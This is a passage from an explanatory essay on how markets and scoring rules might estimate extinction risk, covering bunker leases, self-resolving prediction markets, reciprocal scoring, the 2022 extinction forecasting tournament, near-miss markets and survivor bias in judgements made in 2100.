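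Disasters short of extinction could dominate the price. In a scenario that Hanson extrapolated from deaths in past wars, the yearly chance of a war that kills at least half of humanity is roughly one in a thousand, and the chance of one that leaves fewer than a hundred people alive is one in 500,000. With the values from the main example and year-long tickets, wars that kill at least half of humanity would add about 5 to the ratio. Those that leave fewer than a hundred survivors would account for only 0.01 of that, so the risk of extinction could double or disappear without a noticeable change in the price.

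### What people have built

During the Cold War, the US government built a bunker for members of Congress beneath the Greenbrier, a resort in West Virginia, and kept it secret until a journalist exposed it. Members had no tickets to trade, so there was no market price to observe. Switzerland's communal bunkers wouldn't provide a useful price either, because by one count they have about a million more places than the country has people. If everyone already has a place, nobody will pay for one, however dangerous the world becomes.

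The company Vivos sells protection to the public. A share in one of its group shelters cost $10,000 in 2012, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The New Hot Item on the Housing Market*. Vivos now also runs Vivos xPoint, a site in South Dakota with more than 500 concrete bunkers where the army once stored munitions. Pfankuch, reporting for South Dakota News Watch, found that residents paid up to $55,000 upfront for a 99-year lease, $3,000 for water service, and then $111 a month and $1,124 a year in fees. The owner said he had leased more than 200 bunkers and that residents who leave may lease theirs to someone else.

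So there is something like a resale market, but an observer can't tell from its prices how much a year of protection is worth without knowing the buyer's discount rate, which is the problem Hanson's ratio was meant to solve. Spread over 99 years, an upfront payment of $55,000 is equivalent to about $1,280 a year at an interest rate of 2% and about $2,770 at 5%. The leases also have no matching resort, and some people live at xPoint because they like an off-grid life, so part of the price has nothing to do with disasters.

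Buyers of shelter at the site also have to worry about their contracts in ordinary times. Former residents told Pfankuch that Vivos had evicted them illegally and leased their bunkers again. The owner said he follows the leases and blamed the complaints on a disgruntled minority. One resident, Daniel Sindorf, paid $35,000 upfront in 2020. Vivos later tried to evict him for allegedly brandishing a gun, which a new rule prohibited.

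A lower court decided that the lease wasn't binding, because Vivos could change its rules whenever it liked. In April 2026 the Supreme Court of South Dakota reversed that decision and sent the case back, according to FindLaw's *Vivos xPoint Investment Group, LLC v. Daniel Sindorf*. The court held that Vivos may change the rules with 30 days' notice, but must do so reasonably and in good faith, and may not deprive tenants of what they paid for. The ruling gives a ticket holder some protection as long as the courts are functioning.

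Demand for shelter seems to follow the news. The co-founder of Survival Realty, a website for remote and self-sufficient properties, told Curran and Cameron (2026), in *Outages spark demand for homes with bunkers*, that interest had surged after a run of cyberattacks, technical outages and grounded flights in November 2026. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Most of the buyers were presumably worried about getting groceries and petrol, and even a reliable count of enquiries would mix fear of a long power cut with fear of the end of the world.

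## Paying forecasters by the answers of other forecasters

Refuge tickets remove the interest rate's effect on the price, but traders still wait years for their reward. Some economists and psychologists have therefore proposed paying forecasters within days or months, based on other forecasters' answers.

Suppose an organiser asks for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and promises to pay for accuracy in 2101. The most profitable answer is zero, since only survivors can collect. Now suppose she pays next month instead, according to how close each answer is to the answers of a second group. If D and S are the discount factor and the survival probability for that one month, then:

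value of an answer today = D × S × average payment for that answer

With interest at 5% a year and a hazard rate of 3% a year, D is 0.996 and S is 0.997. As with the two kinds of ticket, both factors cancel out of the comparison, so the organiser doesn't need to know how impatient the forecasters are. But the payment now depends on other forecasters' answers rather than on whether the world ends.

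### A market that settles on its last forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays traders based on a later trader's forecast instead of the event itself. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees the earlier forecasts, combines them with any private information, and reports a probability. After each report, the market has a small fixed probability, α, of stopping. The last forecast becomes the reference forecast, r, which is used in place of the actual outcome.

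The last few traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives a payment for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs. If q is a trader's forecast and q′ is the previous one, then:

payment = r × ln(q ÷ q′) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − q′))

This is the trader's negative cross-entropy minus the previous trader's. Cross-entropy measures how badly one forecast fits another. Ordinary prediction markets can use the same formula, with r equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

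Suppose the question is whether humanity will be extinct by 2100. The market opens at 10%, the reference forecast turns out to be 5%, and the organiser multiplies every payment by $1,000. The first three traders would receive these amounts.

| Trader | Previous forecast | New forecast | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 6% | $15.77 |
| Ben | 6% | 3% | −$4.81 |
| Cara | 3% | 4% | $4.54 |

Ben loses money because he moved the forecast too far. A trader who expects the reference forecast to be 5% on average does best by reporting 5%. Reporting 4% instead would earn her $1.21 less on average, and reporting 10% would earn her $16.71 less.

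The incentive is much weaker for small risks. If the reference forecast is 0.1%, a trader who reports 0.2% loses only 31 cents, although her estimate of the risk of extinction is twice as high. To make traders care about that difference, an organiser would have to multiply the score by far more than $1,000.

Srinivasan and colleagues also show that traders could buy and sell contracts instead of reporting probabilities. In this example, a Yes contract would pay 5 cents when the market stopped and a No contract would pay 95. The Yes contract has a positive price because its owner is paid while everyone is still alive, whereas an ordinary contract that pays out on extinction is worth nothing.

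### When honesty pays

The formula rewards traders for predicting the last forecast, which may differ from what they believe about extinction. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the two match under five assumptions. First, traders care only about their average winnings and reason perfectly, and all of them know this. Second, they start from the same beliefs, and all of them know this too. Third, different private evidence always leads to different forecasts, so later traders can work out what an earlier one knew. Fourth, given the true answer, one trader's evidence reveals nothing about another's. Fifth, everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative but never close to conclusive.

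The last trader then knows, in effect, what everyone before him knew. An honest trader can't predict whether later evidence will raise or lower the forecast, so on average she expects the last forecast to equal her own. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains on average by lying as long as everyone else is honest and believes the others are honest.

A trader near the end could still profit from lying, so the last few get a flat fee. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market opens at 50%, and the first trader's evidence will lead her to believe either 49% or 99%. The second trader, who is also the last, knows almost nothing. If the first trader believes 49% and reports it, she earns about 20 cents at the $1,000 scale. If she reports 99% instead, the second trader believes her and also reports about 99%, and the first trader earns $637.

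The more independent evidence arrives after her report, the less a lie can influence the last forecast. The proof gives an upper limit on the gap between a trader's real belief and the last forecast she expects:

gap ≤ ¼ × ((1 − η) ÷ η − η ÷ (1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^k

Here k is the number of later traders with evidence of their own, η is the smallest probability of any piece of evidence, and δ measures how informative the evidence is. Suppose each trader has a private yes-or-no hint that is right with probability p. Then η is 1 − p, and 1 − δ is 2 × √(p × (1 − p)). The table shows how many later traders are enough to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point.

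| Chance that each hint is right | Later traders needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 55% | 461 |

Evidence about human extinction is probably closer to the bottom row. To average 100 scored traders in that case, an organiser would set α at 1 in 561, and each trader would have only a 44% chance of being scored instead of paid the flat fee. The market would also need hundreds of people with independent evidence. People who forecast extinction tend to read the same few reports, so much of what looks like new evidence would be repetition.

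### Asking everyone at once

In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec published a way to reward honest answers without a sequence of traders. Under his method, the Bayesian truth serum, each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. People score higher for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of a large panel name AI as the greatest threat to humanity, but the typical prediction was 20%. Those who named AI score ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or 0.41, and the others score ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or −0.13. More accurate predictions also raise a person's score.

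The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone whose greatest fear is AI will expect that fear to be more common than the rest of the panel thinks, so he expects his honest answer to score best. But a panel of honest, badly misinformed people can score as well as a panel of honest experts.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a simpler method, which divides skilled forecasters into two separate groups and pays each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. They tested a version of reciprocal scoring in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people from an online survey platform ten questions about matters such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month.

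Two groups competed for prizes, one judged against what happened and the other by how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the group judged against outcomes, −0.52 for the group judged against the panel and −0.34 for the controls. The first two scores were statistically indistinguishable, and both were better than the controls' score.

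On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, people judged by the panel did slightly worse than those judged by outcomes. The difference is hard to interpret because the measure also penalised people for giving wide ranges.

So people who try to predict a good panel's answers can be about as accurate as people who try to predict the real outcomes. But the superforecasters on that panel were competing for a prize that depended on the real outcomes, which gave them a reason to be accurate. A panel forecasting extinction can't be offered such a prize. The questions also concerned the next four weeks, so anyone could look up recent figures and assume the panel would do the same.

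### The tournament of 2022

The largest use of reciprocal scoring for catastrophes was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), written shortly before the tournament began, presents the method as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for topics where nobody can check the answer.

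According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the money rewarded persuading others, forecasting nearer events such as a small pandemic, and guessing what other people would guess, rather than predicting extinction.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
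| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI forecasts in the last column come from about 30 specialists in AI. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. If the risk is constant, the two figures for extinction from any cause correspond to hazard rates of about 0.013% and 0.08% a year. Risks this small would move a bond yield by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the tournament gives estimates of risks that can't be read from bond prices.

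However, the numbers come from unusual people. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Concern about extinction is common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suspected that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers were especially open to unorthodox beliefs.

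The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also reported that the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This would be evidence for the lower figures if people who are good at predicting other forecasters' views are also good at predicting events. But people often assume that others think as they do. If most participants gave low figures, those who believed in low figures themselves would predict the others well without knowing more about extinction.

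The first check against events came in September 2025, after 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The median forecast of the whole group was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals failed to beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

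Accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with beliefs about long-run risk, so the results don't help to choose between the estimates of 1% and 6%. They also weaken the case for choosing an extinction panel by its record on short-run questions. Reciprocal scoring is supposed to be trustworthy in large part because the panel is chosen this way.

### Are people paid to guess the consensus?

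People who earn money by matching other forecasters may aim for the consensus instead of the truth. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone.

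They reply that the group should include at least one person, Anna, who always does the serious work. If the others know that someone like Anna is taking part, and expect anyone who does the work to reach the same answer, their only chance of winning the prize is to do the work themselves. They suggest recruiting people with strong records who care about their reputations, keeping the teams anonymous to prevent collusion, and asking outside judges to reward good reasoning.

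The tournament contradicts the assumption that careful people will converge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters discussed the risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much. If one forecaster like Anna says 1% and another says 6%, the others have to guess which of them will decide the payment.

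An expert who believes the probability is 6% and faces a panel of superforecasters loses about $33 under the $1,000 formula if he reports 6% instead of 1%. A superforecaster who believes it is 1% and faces a panel of experts loses about $59 if he honestly reports 1% instead of 6%. Whoever chooses the panel therefore strongly influences the answer, much as whoever chooses a discount factor influences the probability inferred from a survival contract.

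#### When everyone knows the usual answer

A well-known estimate can also draw forecasts towards it. In a mathematical model by Karger and colleagues, forecasters care about both the truth and matching the average forecast, and they all report honest estimates. But the model assumes that forecasters start with no shared information.

Suppose instead that everyone has seen a published estimate of 100 million pandemic deaths, and that one forecaster's own research suggests 500 million. If both sources are equally reliable, her honest estimate is 300 million. She expects other people's research to centre on 300 million too, but she knows that they have also seen the published figure and will lean towards it. So she leans towards it as well, and so do they, for the same reason. If β is the share of her concern that goes to matching others, and they all reason alike, the weight she gives to her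 own research is:

weight = (1 − β) ÷ (2 − β)

| Concern for matching others | Weight on own research | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 300 million |
| 50% | 33% | 233 million |
| 90% | 9% | 136 million |
| 100% | 0% | 100 million |

A forecaster who cares only about the prize ignores her own research. Anyone joining an extinction tournament today can look up the 2022 medians, which could have the same effect as the published estimate.

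Karger and colleagues recommend using large teams to deal with private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, so a forecaster can safely use it. Large teams help with facts that others can look up, but less with a personal judgement about how dangerous AI is, which nobody on the other team can discover.

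In principle the self-resolving market deals with this better, because later traders see each forecast and can learn from it, but they have to be willing to. Suppose everyone knows that 1% is the respectable answer and expects the last trader to give it whatever happens. The first trader earns $71 by moving the forecast from 10% to 1%, and everyone who repeats 1% earns nothing. A later trader with good evidence for 5% would lose about $25 by forecasting 5%.

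Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge equilibria like this one but consider them less plausible, since nearly everyone would earn more if everyone were honest. But no trader can bring about that change alone, and people may settle on a respectable number without noticing that they have coordinated.

#### When everyone makes the same mistake

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two separate teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters to predict American deaths from Covid-19 and how 13 policies would change them. They paid each forecaster according to how close their predictions were to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020, though both teams could still have been wrong.

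The combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in just the first nine months of 2021. Nobody can say whether prizes for real outcomes would have produced better forecasts, but the agreement between the teams did not reveal the error. Of the 19 people who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs and seven said they sometimes hadn't.

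AI progress similarly surprised the tournament's participants. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Suppose someone in 2022 had believed the chance was 50%, and the organiser had used the superforecasters' 2.3% as the reference forecast. Under the $1,000 formula, reporting 50% would have earned them about $584 less than reporting 2.3%. A market that paid according to the actual outcome would have paid them $3,079 more for reporting 50%.

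In that case the event eventually showed who was right, but after extinction nobody would be left to correct the panel. Even the form of the question can cause a shared error. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. Two panels that both used percentages could agree perfectly and still share an error that wouldn't show up in either panel's scores.

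The scheme also fails if nobody knows anything useful. The last trader in a self-resolving market is a good substitute for the truth only because he has collected other people's evidence, and if they have none, he has collected only their guesses. A panel that judged the risk decades later would probably know more, but forecasters would again have to wait for their payment and survive to receive it.

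Some participants may also accept a loss to mislead others, such as a campaigner who wants extinction to look more likely or a company that wants it to look less likely. If 5 of 100 traders are manipulators and each trader is equally likely to be last, there is a 5% chance that a manipulator decides everyone's payment. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several reference forecasts, which would limit the influence of any one of them.

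### Experiments and newer designs

Some researchers expect traders to answer the question as asked even if their payment depends only on other traders. In *Self-Resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) argue that traders need something to coordinate on, and that the question itself is the only thing all of them are sure to notice. They tested a market that paid traders by its own closing price, a cruder design than that of Srinivasan and colleagues.

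Six people took part in ten rounds. In each round, three of them traded in an ordinary market and three in a self-resolving one. Both groups estimated the share of black balls in a virtual urn from the same random draws. The markets closed at an unpredictable time, so nobody could be sure of making the final trade.

Closing prices in the self-resolving markets missed the true share by 9.6 percentage points on average, compared with 13.1 points in the ordinary ones. One round accounts for the difference. The true share in that round was 28%, and the ordinary market closed at 72% while the self-resolving one closed at 24%. Without that round, the average error is 10.2 points in the self-resolving markets and 9.6 in the ordinary ones, so the two kinds of market were about equally accurate.

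Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say that the experiment was too small to detect a difference statistically. They also told traders in the self-resolving markets that the price represented the market's judgement of the draws, which may have encouraged those traders to trade on the draws. An urn is also an easy case, because everyone receives relevant evidence and there is no conventional answer to copy. Forecasters of extinction have much less evidence and many published numbers to copy.

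*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, is sceptical of markets that settle on their own price and compares them to a bubble in an asset with no underlying value. It also dismisses one apparent success, a 2019 market that correctly predicted 75% of the results when researchers repeated earlier studies. The traders in that market had expected to be paid by the real results, but the organisers paid them by the final prices because the repeat studies were taking too long.

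The review classes Srinivasan and colleagues' design separately, as a sequence of forecasters who predict each other and not really a market. Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to future work and called them the most important next step.

Newer evidence suggests that scoring people against their peers can reveal skill. *WOMAC* (2025) compares each forecaster with the combination of other people's forecasts that best fits the actual results. On real forecasting data, this predicted who would do well on further questions more reliably than scoring people directly against the results. A single outcome involves a lot of luck, and a good combined forecast involves less. But the method needs actual results to find the best combination, so it can't settle a disagreement between two groups about extinction.

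Two designs from 2026 try to elicit people's reasons as well as their forecasts. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, connect a self-resolving play-money market to a chat. They argue that the design has an equilibrium in which experts directly share what they know. This would address the problem of a forecaster whose research nobody else can see, though the argument is theoretical.

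*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which traders submit evidence that others can inspect. Once there is enough evidence, the market picks a winning answer at random, with better odds for answers that more of the evidence supports. The main example is deciding which of two AI models is better at a task. Each piece of evidence is a test question, and the share of correct answers is close to what people want to know.

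Extinction is different, because the share of evidence that points to danger is not the probability of danger. Suppose 60 of 100 accepted pieces of evidence suggest humanity will die out by 2100, and 40 suggest it won't. The chance that the market settles on extinction then depends on a setting called the temperature, which controls how strongly the odds favour the better-supported answer. At a temperature of 1 the chance is 55%, and at 0.1 it is 88%. To make money, a trader has to forecast that chance, whatever she believes about extinction.

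## Bets on later prices, near misses and survivors' judgements

A panel that scores forecasts within a month knows little more than the forecasters do. An organiser could instead settle bets on later evidence that doesn't require a catastrophe, such as next year's market prices or the number of laboratory accidents. She could also leave the verdict to any people living in 2100.

### Betting on a later price

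Fox suggested betting on how people will bet when they are closer to the event, because they will probably know more by then. He called the method indirect and imperfect, but thought it might be the best one available for extreme futures.

Take the survival contract that pays $1 in 20 years and costs 50 cents today. If nothing changes, it will cost about 52 cents next year, when it has 19 years left. A side bet could pay whatever that price turns out to be. Its value is:

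value today = D₁ × S₁ × average price next year if the world survives

D₁ and S₁ are the discount factor and the survival probability for one year only. Together they take off less than two cents, but the 52 cents still reflects 19 years of impatience and danger.

A trader who foresees a lasting rise of one percentage point in either the hazard rate or interest rates expects next year's price to be about 43 cents. The payout of a bet on next year's ratio of refuge to resort ticket prices would not depend on interest rates, but it would depend on the value of a place in the shelter.

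Contracts on later prices are already common. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Polymarket's five- and fifteen-minute contracts on cryptocurrency prices traded more than $4 billion within months of their launch. Such contracts give their holders a reason to push the underlying price at settlement. A commenter on *Higher-order forecasts*, an essay about forecasting other forecasts, warned that this could make the original market less reliable, as apparently happened when Polymarket opened a side market on the price of its Second Coming contract.

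### Chains of short bets

An organiser could forecast a distant question by linking short bets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* discusses such a chain for whether America's GDP will exceed China's in 2100. Traders in 2095 would bet on the answer, traders in 2090 would bet on the 2095 price, and so on back to the present. Nobody would have to tie up money for more than five years.

The chain fails for extinction because its last contract, traded in 2095 and paying if humanity is extinct by 2100, is worth nothing. Traders in the 2090 market should therefore forecast a price of zero, and so should traders in every earlier market.

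A chain of survival contracts has a different problem. *Iterative Prediction Markets* recommends yearly links to remove the discount for waiting to be paid, using the example of a contract against the discovery of faster-than-light travel before 2030 that costs 90 cents. A reader replied that everyone would expect the price to be 91 cents the next year, then 92, and eventually 100. The first price could still include the discount even if each year's price matched what traders had expected.

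The same reader considered settling each market in the chain on whether the next market's price is above 50%. If the final event is rolling a six with a die, every earlier market would go to zero, because one in six is below 50%. The discount might no longer matter, but the earlier prices would no longer reflect the probability of the event.

Links that settle on stated beliefs instead of prices would keep interest rates out of the estimate but would still lose some of the risk. If the chance of extinction by 2100 is 10%, including one percentage point in the coming year, the people alive next year should put the remaining risk at 9 ÷ 99, or 9.1%. That is close enough to 10% for a single one-year bet, but a chain that runs to 2100 loses a little more of the risk at each link until none is left.

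Disagreement between forecasters distorts the chain further. Allen, Morris and Shin show in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* that when traders are risk averse and hold assets only briefly, today's price depends on the average expectation of tomorrow's price, which can differ from the average expectation of the asset's final value.

A well-known estimate can open such a gap, as it can among forecasters paid to match each other. Suppose the published risk is 1%, people's private research points to 5% on average, and everyone gives the two equal weight. The average belief is 3%, but people expect others to lean towards the published figure too, so on average they expect others to believe 2%. If nobody sees anyone else's research and people must forecast what others expect, their average forecast falls to 1.5%.

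A chain may also add little to an ordinary market, since traders can already buy a long contract and sell it next year. Astral Codex Ten argues that short bets can magnify the return from small differences in probability. Someone who knows that a 50% chance is really 52% can earn only 4% by buying and waiting, but could double her money by betting on which five-point range the next price will fall in. The higher return would attract better-informed traders, although on a survival contract they might be experts on interest rates rather than on existential risk.

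If few people trade, the chain may not work. In Dow and Gorton's model (*Arbitrage Chains*, 1994), an informed trader with a short horizon buys only if another informed trader is likely to push the price up before he has to sell. If there is an 80% chance each year that such a buyer arrives, the chance that one arrives every year for 20 years is about 1%. Prices therefore do not reflect information about distant events until the date is near.

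Fox also suggested betting on milestones in AI safety research, such as the first doctoral thesis on the subject or a discussion in Congress. These bets would settle within a few years and would not depend on a later market. But they would measure how seriously people take the danger, and he thought earlier milestones had been only weak evidence that the danger was real.

### Claims with no settlement date

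Some claims about survival have no final date. "An asteroid impact will eventually happen" is verifiable, so a contract can pay $1 when it happens. "An impact will never happen" is falsifiable, so a contract can pay the holder $1 immediately and require her to return it if an impact happens. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, extend this approach to more complicated claims.

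One such claim is that humanity will some day build an asteroid defence that never fails. No single observation can prove or refute it, because a working defence may fail later and a failed one may be followed by a better one. Checking the record each year doesn't work either. If the first defence lasts one year, the second two years, the third three and so on, there will always be one that hasn't failed yet, even though each eventually will.

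Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh turn the claim into a game. The holder of the contract names a finite set of defences, and the issuer then names a finite set of future dates for testing them. If the holder picks the 50th defence, the issuer picks the 51st year and wins. Traders bid for the right to play, so the price depends on who they expect to win.

In an idealised market of competing computer programs, the price approaches $1 if some program can always win as the holder, and $0 if one can always win as the issuer. The proof concerns prices after unlimited time, and it doesn't establish what the price means when neither side has such a program. *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, a less formal account of the design, acknowledges that the effort needed to find a winning strategy may affect the price, and that traders may be unable to return money they have received.

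Neither account deals with discounting, which matters a great deal when a debt may fall due centuries from now. With a constant hazard rate h and an interest rate r, the contract that no impact will ever happen is worth:

price = 1 − h ÷ (r + h)

If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, an impact is certain to happen eventually, so the claim is false. At an interest rate of 2%, the contract would still cost 95 cents, because the holder gets a dollar now and will probably not repay it for a very long time. If the impact would kill everyone, the holder never repays it, and the contract is worth $1 whatever the risk. The design therefore works for claims without a deadline only if someone would be left to settle them.

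### Trading on near misses

People survive near misses, so they can collect on bets about them. In *Futarchy xrisks and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong suggests markets on a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and rates of nuclear or biotechnology accidents. He argues that these events happen repeatedly, so people who underestimate their likelihood lose money as regularly as people who overestimate it.

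If near misses happen at random, once a year on average, a contract that pays $1 if at least one happens in a given year is worth 63 cents. A trader who thinks they happen once a decade on average would value it at under 10 cents. If he sells such a contract every year at that price, he has less than a 1% chance of going five years without a loss.

Each contract lasts only a year, so the discount is small and interest on stakes can remove it. The remaining difficulty is how to get from near misses to catastrophes:

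yearly rate of catastrophe = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

The market supplies only the first factor. *What we could learn from the frequency of near misses*, an essay on LessWrong, tries to estimate the second from industrial safety research. Some studies find 50 to 100 near misses for every accident, and others find 300, 600 or 3,000. At one near miss a year, these ratios imply very different risks.

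| Near misses per catastrophe | Yearly rate of catastrophe | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 86% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 600 | 0.17% | 15% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

The essay uses 100 and concludes that a global catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years. One commenter estimated the chance of nuclear winter at 0.21% to 63% per century, assuming 63 years of cold war per century, between 0.1 and 1 near misses in each of those years, and one nuclear winter per 100 to 3,000 near misses. The upper figure is an expected number of wars, and the chance of at least one is 47%. A perfect near-miss market would settle the tenfold disagreement about how often near misses happen, but not the thirtyfold disagreement about how dangerous each one is.

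The near misses provide some evidence about the second factor. *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely as the number of* (Grilo 2024) argues that a long run of near misses without a catastrophe suggests each was unlikely to end in one. If each dangerous year had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of surviving 20 of them would be about one in a million. If each had a 5% chance, it would be 36%.

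Grilo then estimates both factors with a version of Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from an even chance and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Over 80 years without a catastrophe, the estimated risk for the next year is 0.61% if none of those years included a near miss, 1.16% if 20 did, and 1.20% if all 80 did. On this model, once there have been many near misses, further ones hardly change the estimate, so a market's correct forecast of 80 rather than 20 would reveal almost nothing about the risk of catastrophe.

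People may also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which found that people underestimate the next danger and take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. A market in near misses would correct forecasts of how often they happen, but it would not stop people from misinterpreting them.

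The contract is also difficult to write. Astronomers can measure how close an asteroid came, but a government may hide a laboratory accident or a false missile alarm. One participant in the discussion of the LessWrong essay guessed that the public knows of only one in ten near misses with nuclear weapons. If governments disclosed two in ten instead, reported near misses would double even if the world were no more dangerous. Better warning systems could also raise the count while making a catastrophe less likely, because they would catch more incidents early.

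Near-miss contracts pay out while the economy still functions, so someone could also profit from them by causing an accident. A reader of Fox's post raised this worry about bets on small disasters such as a poisoned water supply. Another reader replied that a saboteur could already bet against oil companies and blow up a pipeline, yet nobody seemed to have funded terrorism that way.

### A verdict from 2100

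People who survive the century will have far more evidence than a single year's accidents provide. Manifold's play-money market *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign to* depends on a panel of experts in 2100. They will estimate the probability that humanity would survive from the start of 2024 to the start of 2100, and express their uncertainty as a Beta distribution.

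A Beta distribution has two parameters, alpha and beta, which behave roughly like counts of successes and failures. The average probability of success is:

α ÷ (α + β)

Someone who knows nothing about a coin might start with an alpha and a beta of 1, which gives heads an average probability of 50%. After one head, alpha becomes 2 and the average rises to 67%. Subtracting that head from alpha returns the average to 50%.

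The experts in 2100 will likewise have seen humanity survive once, so a companion market, Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign to*, settles on their alpha minus one. The first market uses their beta unchanged. If the experts report an alpha of 4 and a beta of 2, they put the chance of survival at 67%. Subtracting one from alpha lowers that to 60%, so the estimated risk is 40%.

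In the available copies, the markets stood at an alpha of 1 and a beta of 2.2, which would imply a 69% risk. Only three people had traded on beta and apparently nobody on alpha, so the figure means very little.

Paying forecasters in 2100 needn't change which answer is best for them to give. If an organiser pays according to a scoring rule and the forecaster stakes nothing, discounting and the risk of not surviving reduce the value of every answer by the same proportion, so the answer with the highest average payment is still best. The same is true when other forecasters' answers decide the payment. But at an interest rate of 5% and a 60% chance of survival, a dollar promised for 2100 is worth less than two cents today, and few people would do much research for that. If traders had to buy contracts instead, the long wait could also keep them from correcting a wrong price.

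### What survivors can't correct

Subtracting one works if the experts have learned only that they survived. They will probably know much more, including how close some disasters came and whether feared technologies turned out to be dangerous. Suppose the risk was equally likely to be 80% or zero, so that the true risk, seen from 2024, is 40%. Of every 100 such worlds, the 50 safe ones all survive, but only 10 of the 50 dangerous ones do. If the panel in each surviving world discovers which kind it lived in, 10 panels will report a risk of 80% and 50 will report zero, giving an average of 13%.

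The subtraction barely helps here. A panel that had become nearly certain that the risk was 80% might report an alpha of 200 and a beta of 800. Subtracting one from alpha lowers the estimated chance of survival from 20% to 19.9%. No adjustment to the surviving panels' answers can supply answers from the 40 panels that don't exist.

In general, if the panel learns the exact risk:

average judgement among survivors = true risk − variance of the risk ÷ (1 − true risk)

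The variance measures how much the danger differs between possible worlds. In each row of this table, the two levels of danger are equally likely and the true risk is 40%.

| Possible levels of danger | Average judgement among survivors |
|---|---|
| 40% in every world | 40% |
| 30% or 50% | 38% |
| 20% or 60% | 33% |
| 0% or 80% | 13% |

The same bias can affect estimates of small risks. If there is a 1 in 80 chance that the danger is 80%, and otherwise there is no danger, the true risk is 1%, but survivors judge it to be 0.2% on average.

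A forecaster in 2024 who is paid for matching the panel has a reason to report the biased figure. Suppose the payment is $1,000 × (1 − error²), where an error of 10 percentage points counts as 0.1. In the example with an even chance of 80% or zero, she expects to earn $71 more in 2100 by answering 13% than by giving her honest answer of 40%.

The organiser could fix this by dividing the payment by the chance of survival that the panel reports. The payment would then be five times as large for a reported risk of 80% as for a reported risk of zero, which makes up for the four fifths of dangerous worlds that have no panel. The forecaster's best answer would again be 40%. This works only if the panel ignores its own survival when it estimates the risk. The payments also grow without limit as the risk approaches 100%. If extinction was certain in some of the possible worlds, no payment can make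 up for their missing panels.

Another approach is to ask the survivors what people should have believed at the time. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* asks what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or a worse fate, before 2075. It stood at 38% with 17 traders. In the example above, a panel that used only the evidence available in 2023 would answer 40% in both kinds of world, so the bias would disappear. But the panel would have to ignore what it had learned since, and one commenter expected the hindsight bias to be enormous. Another replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without hindsight bias.
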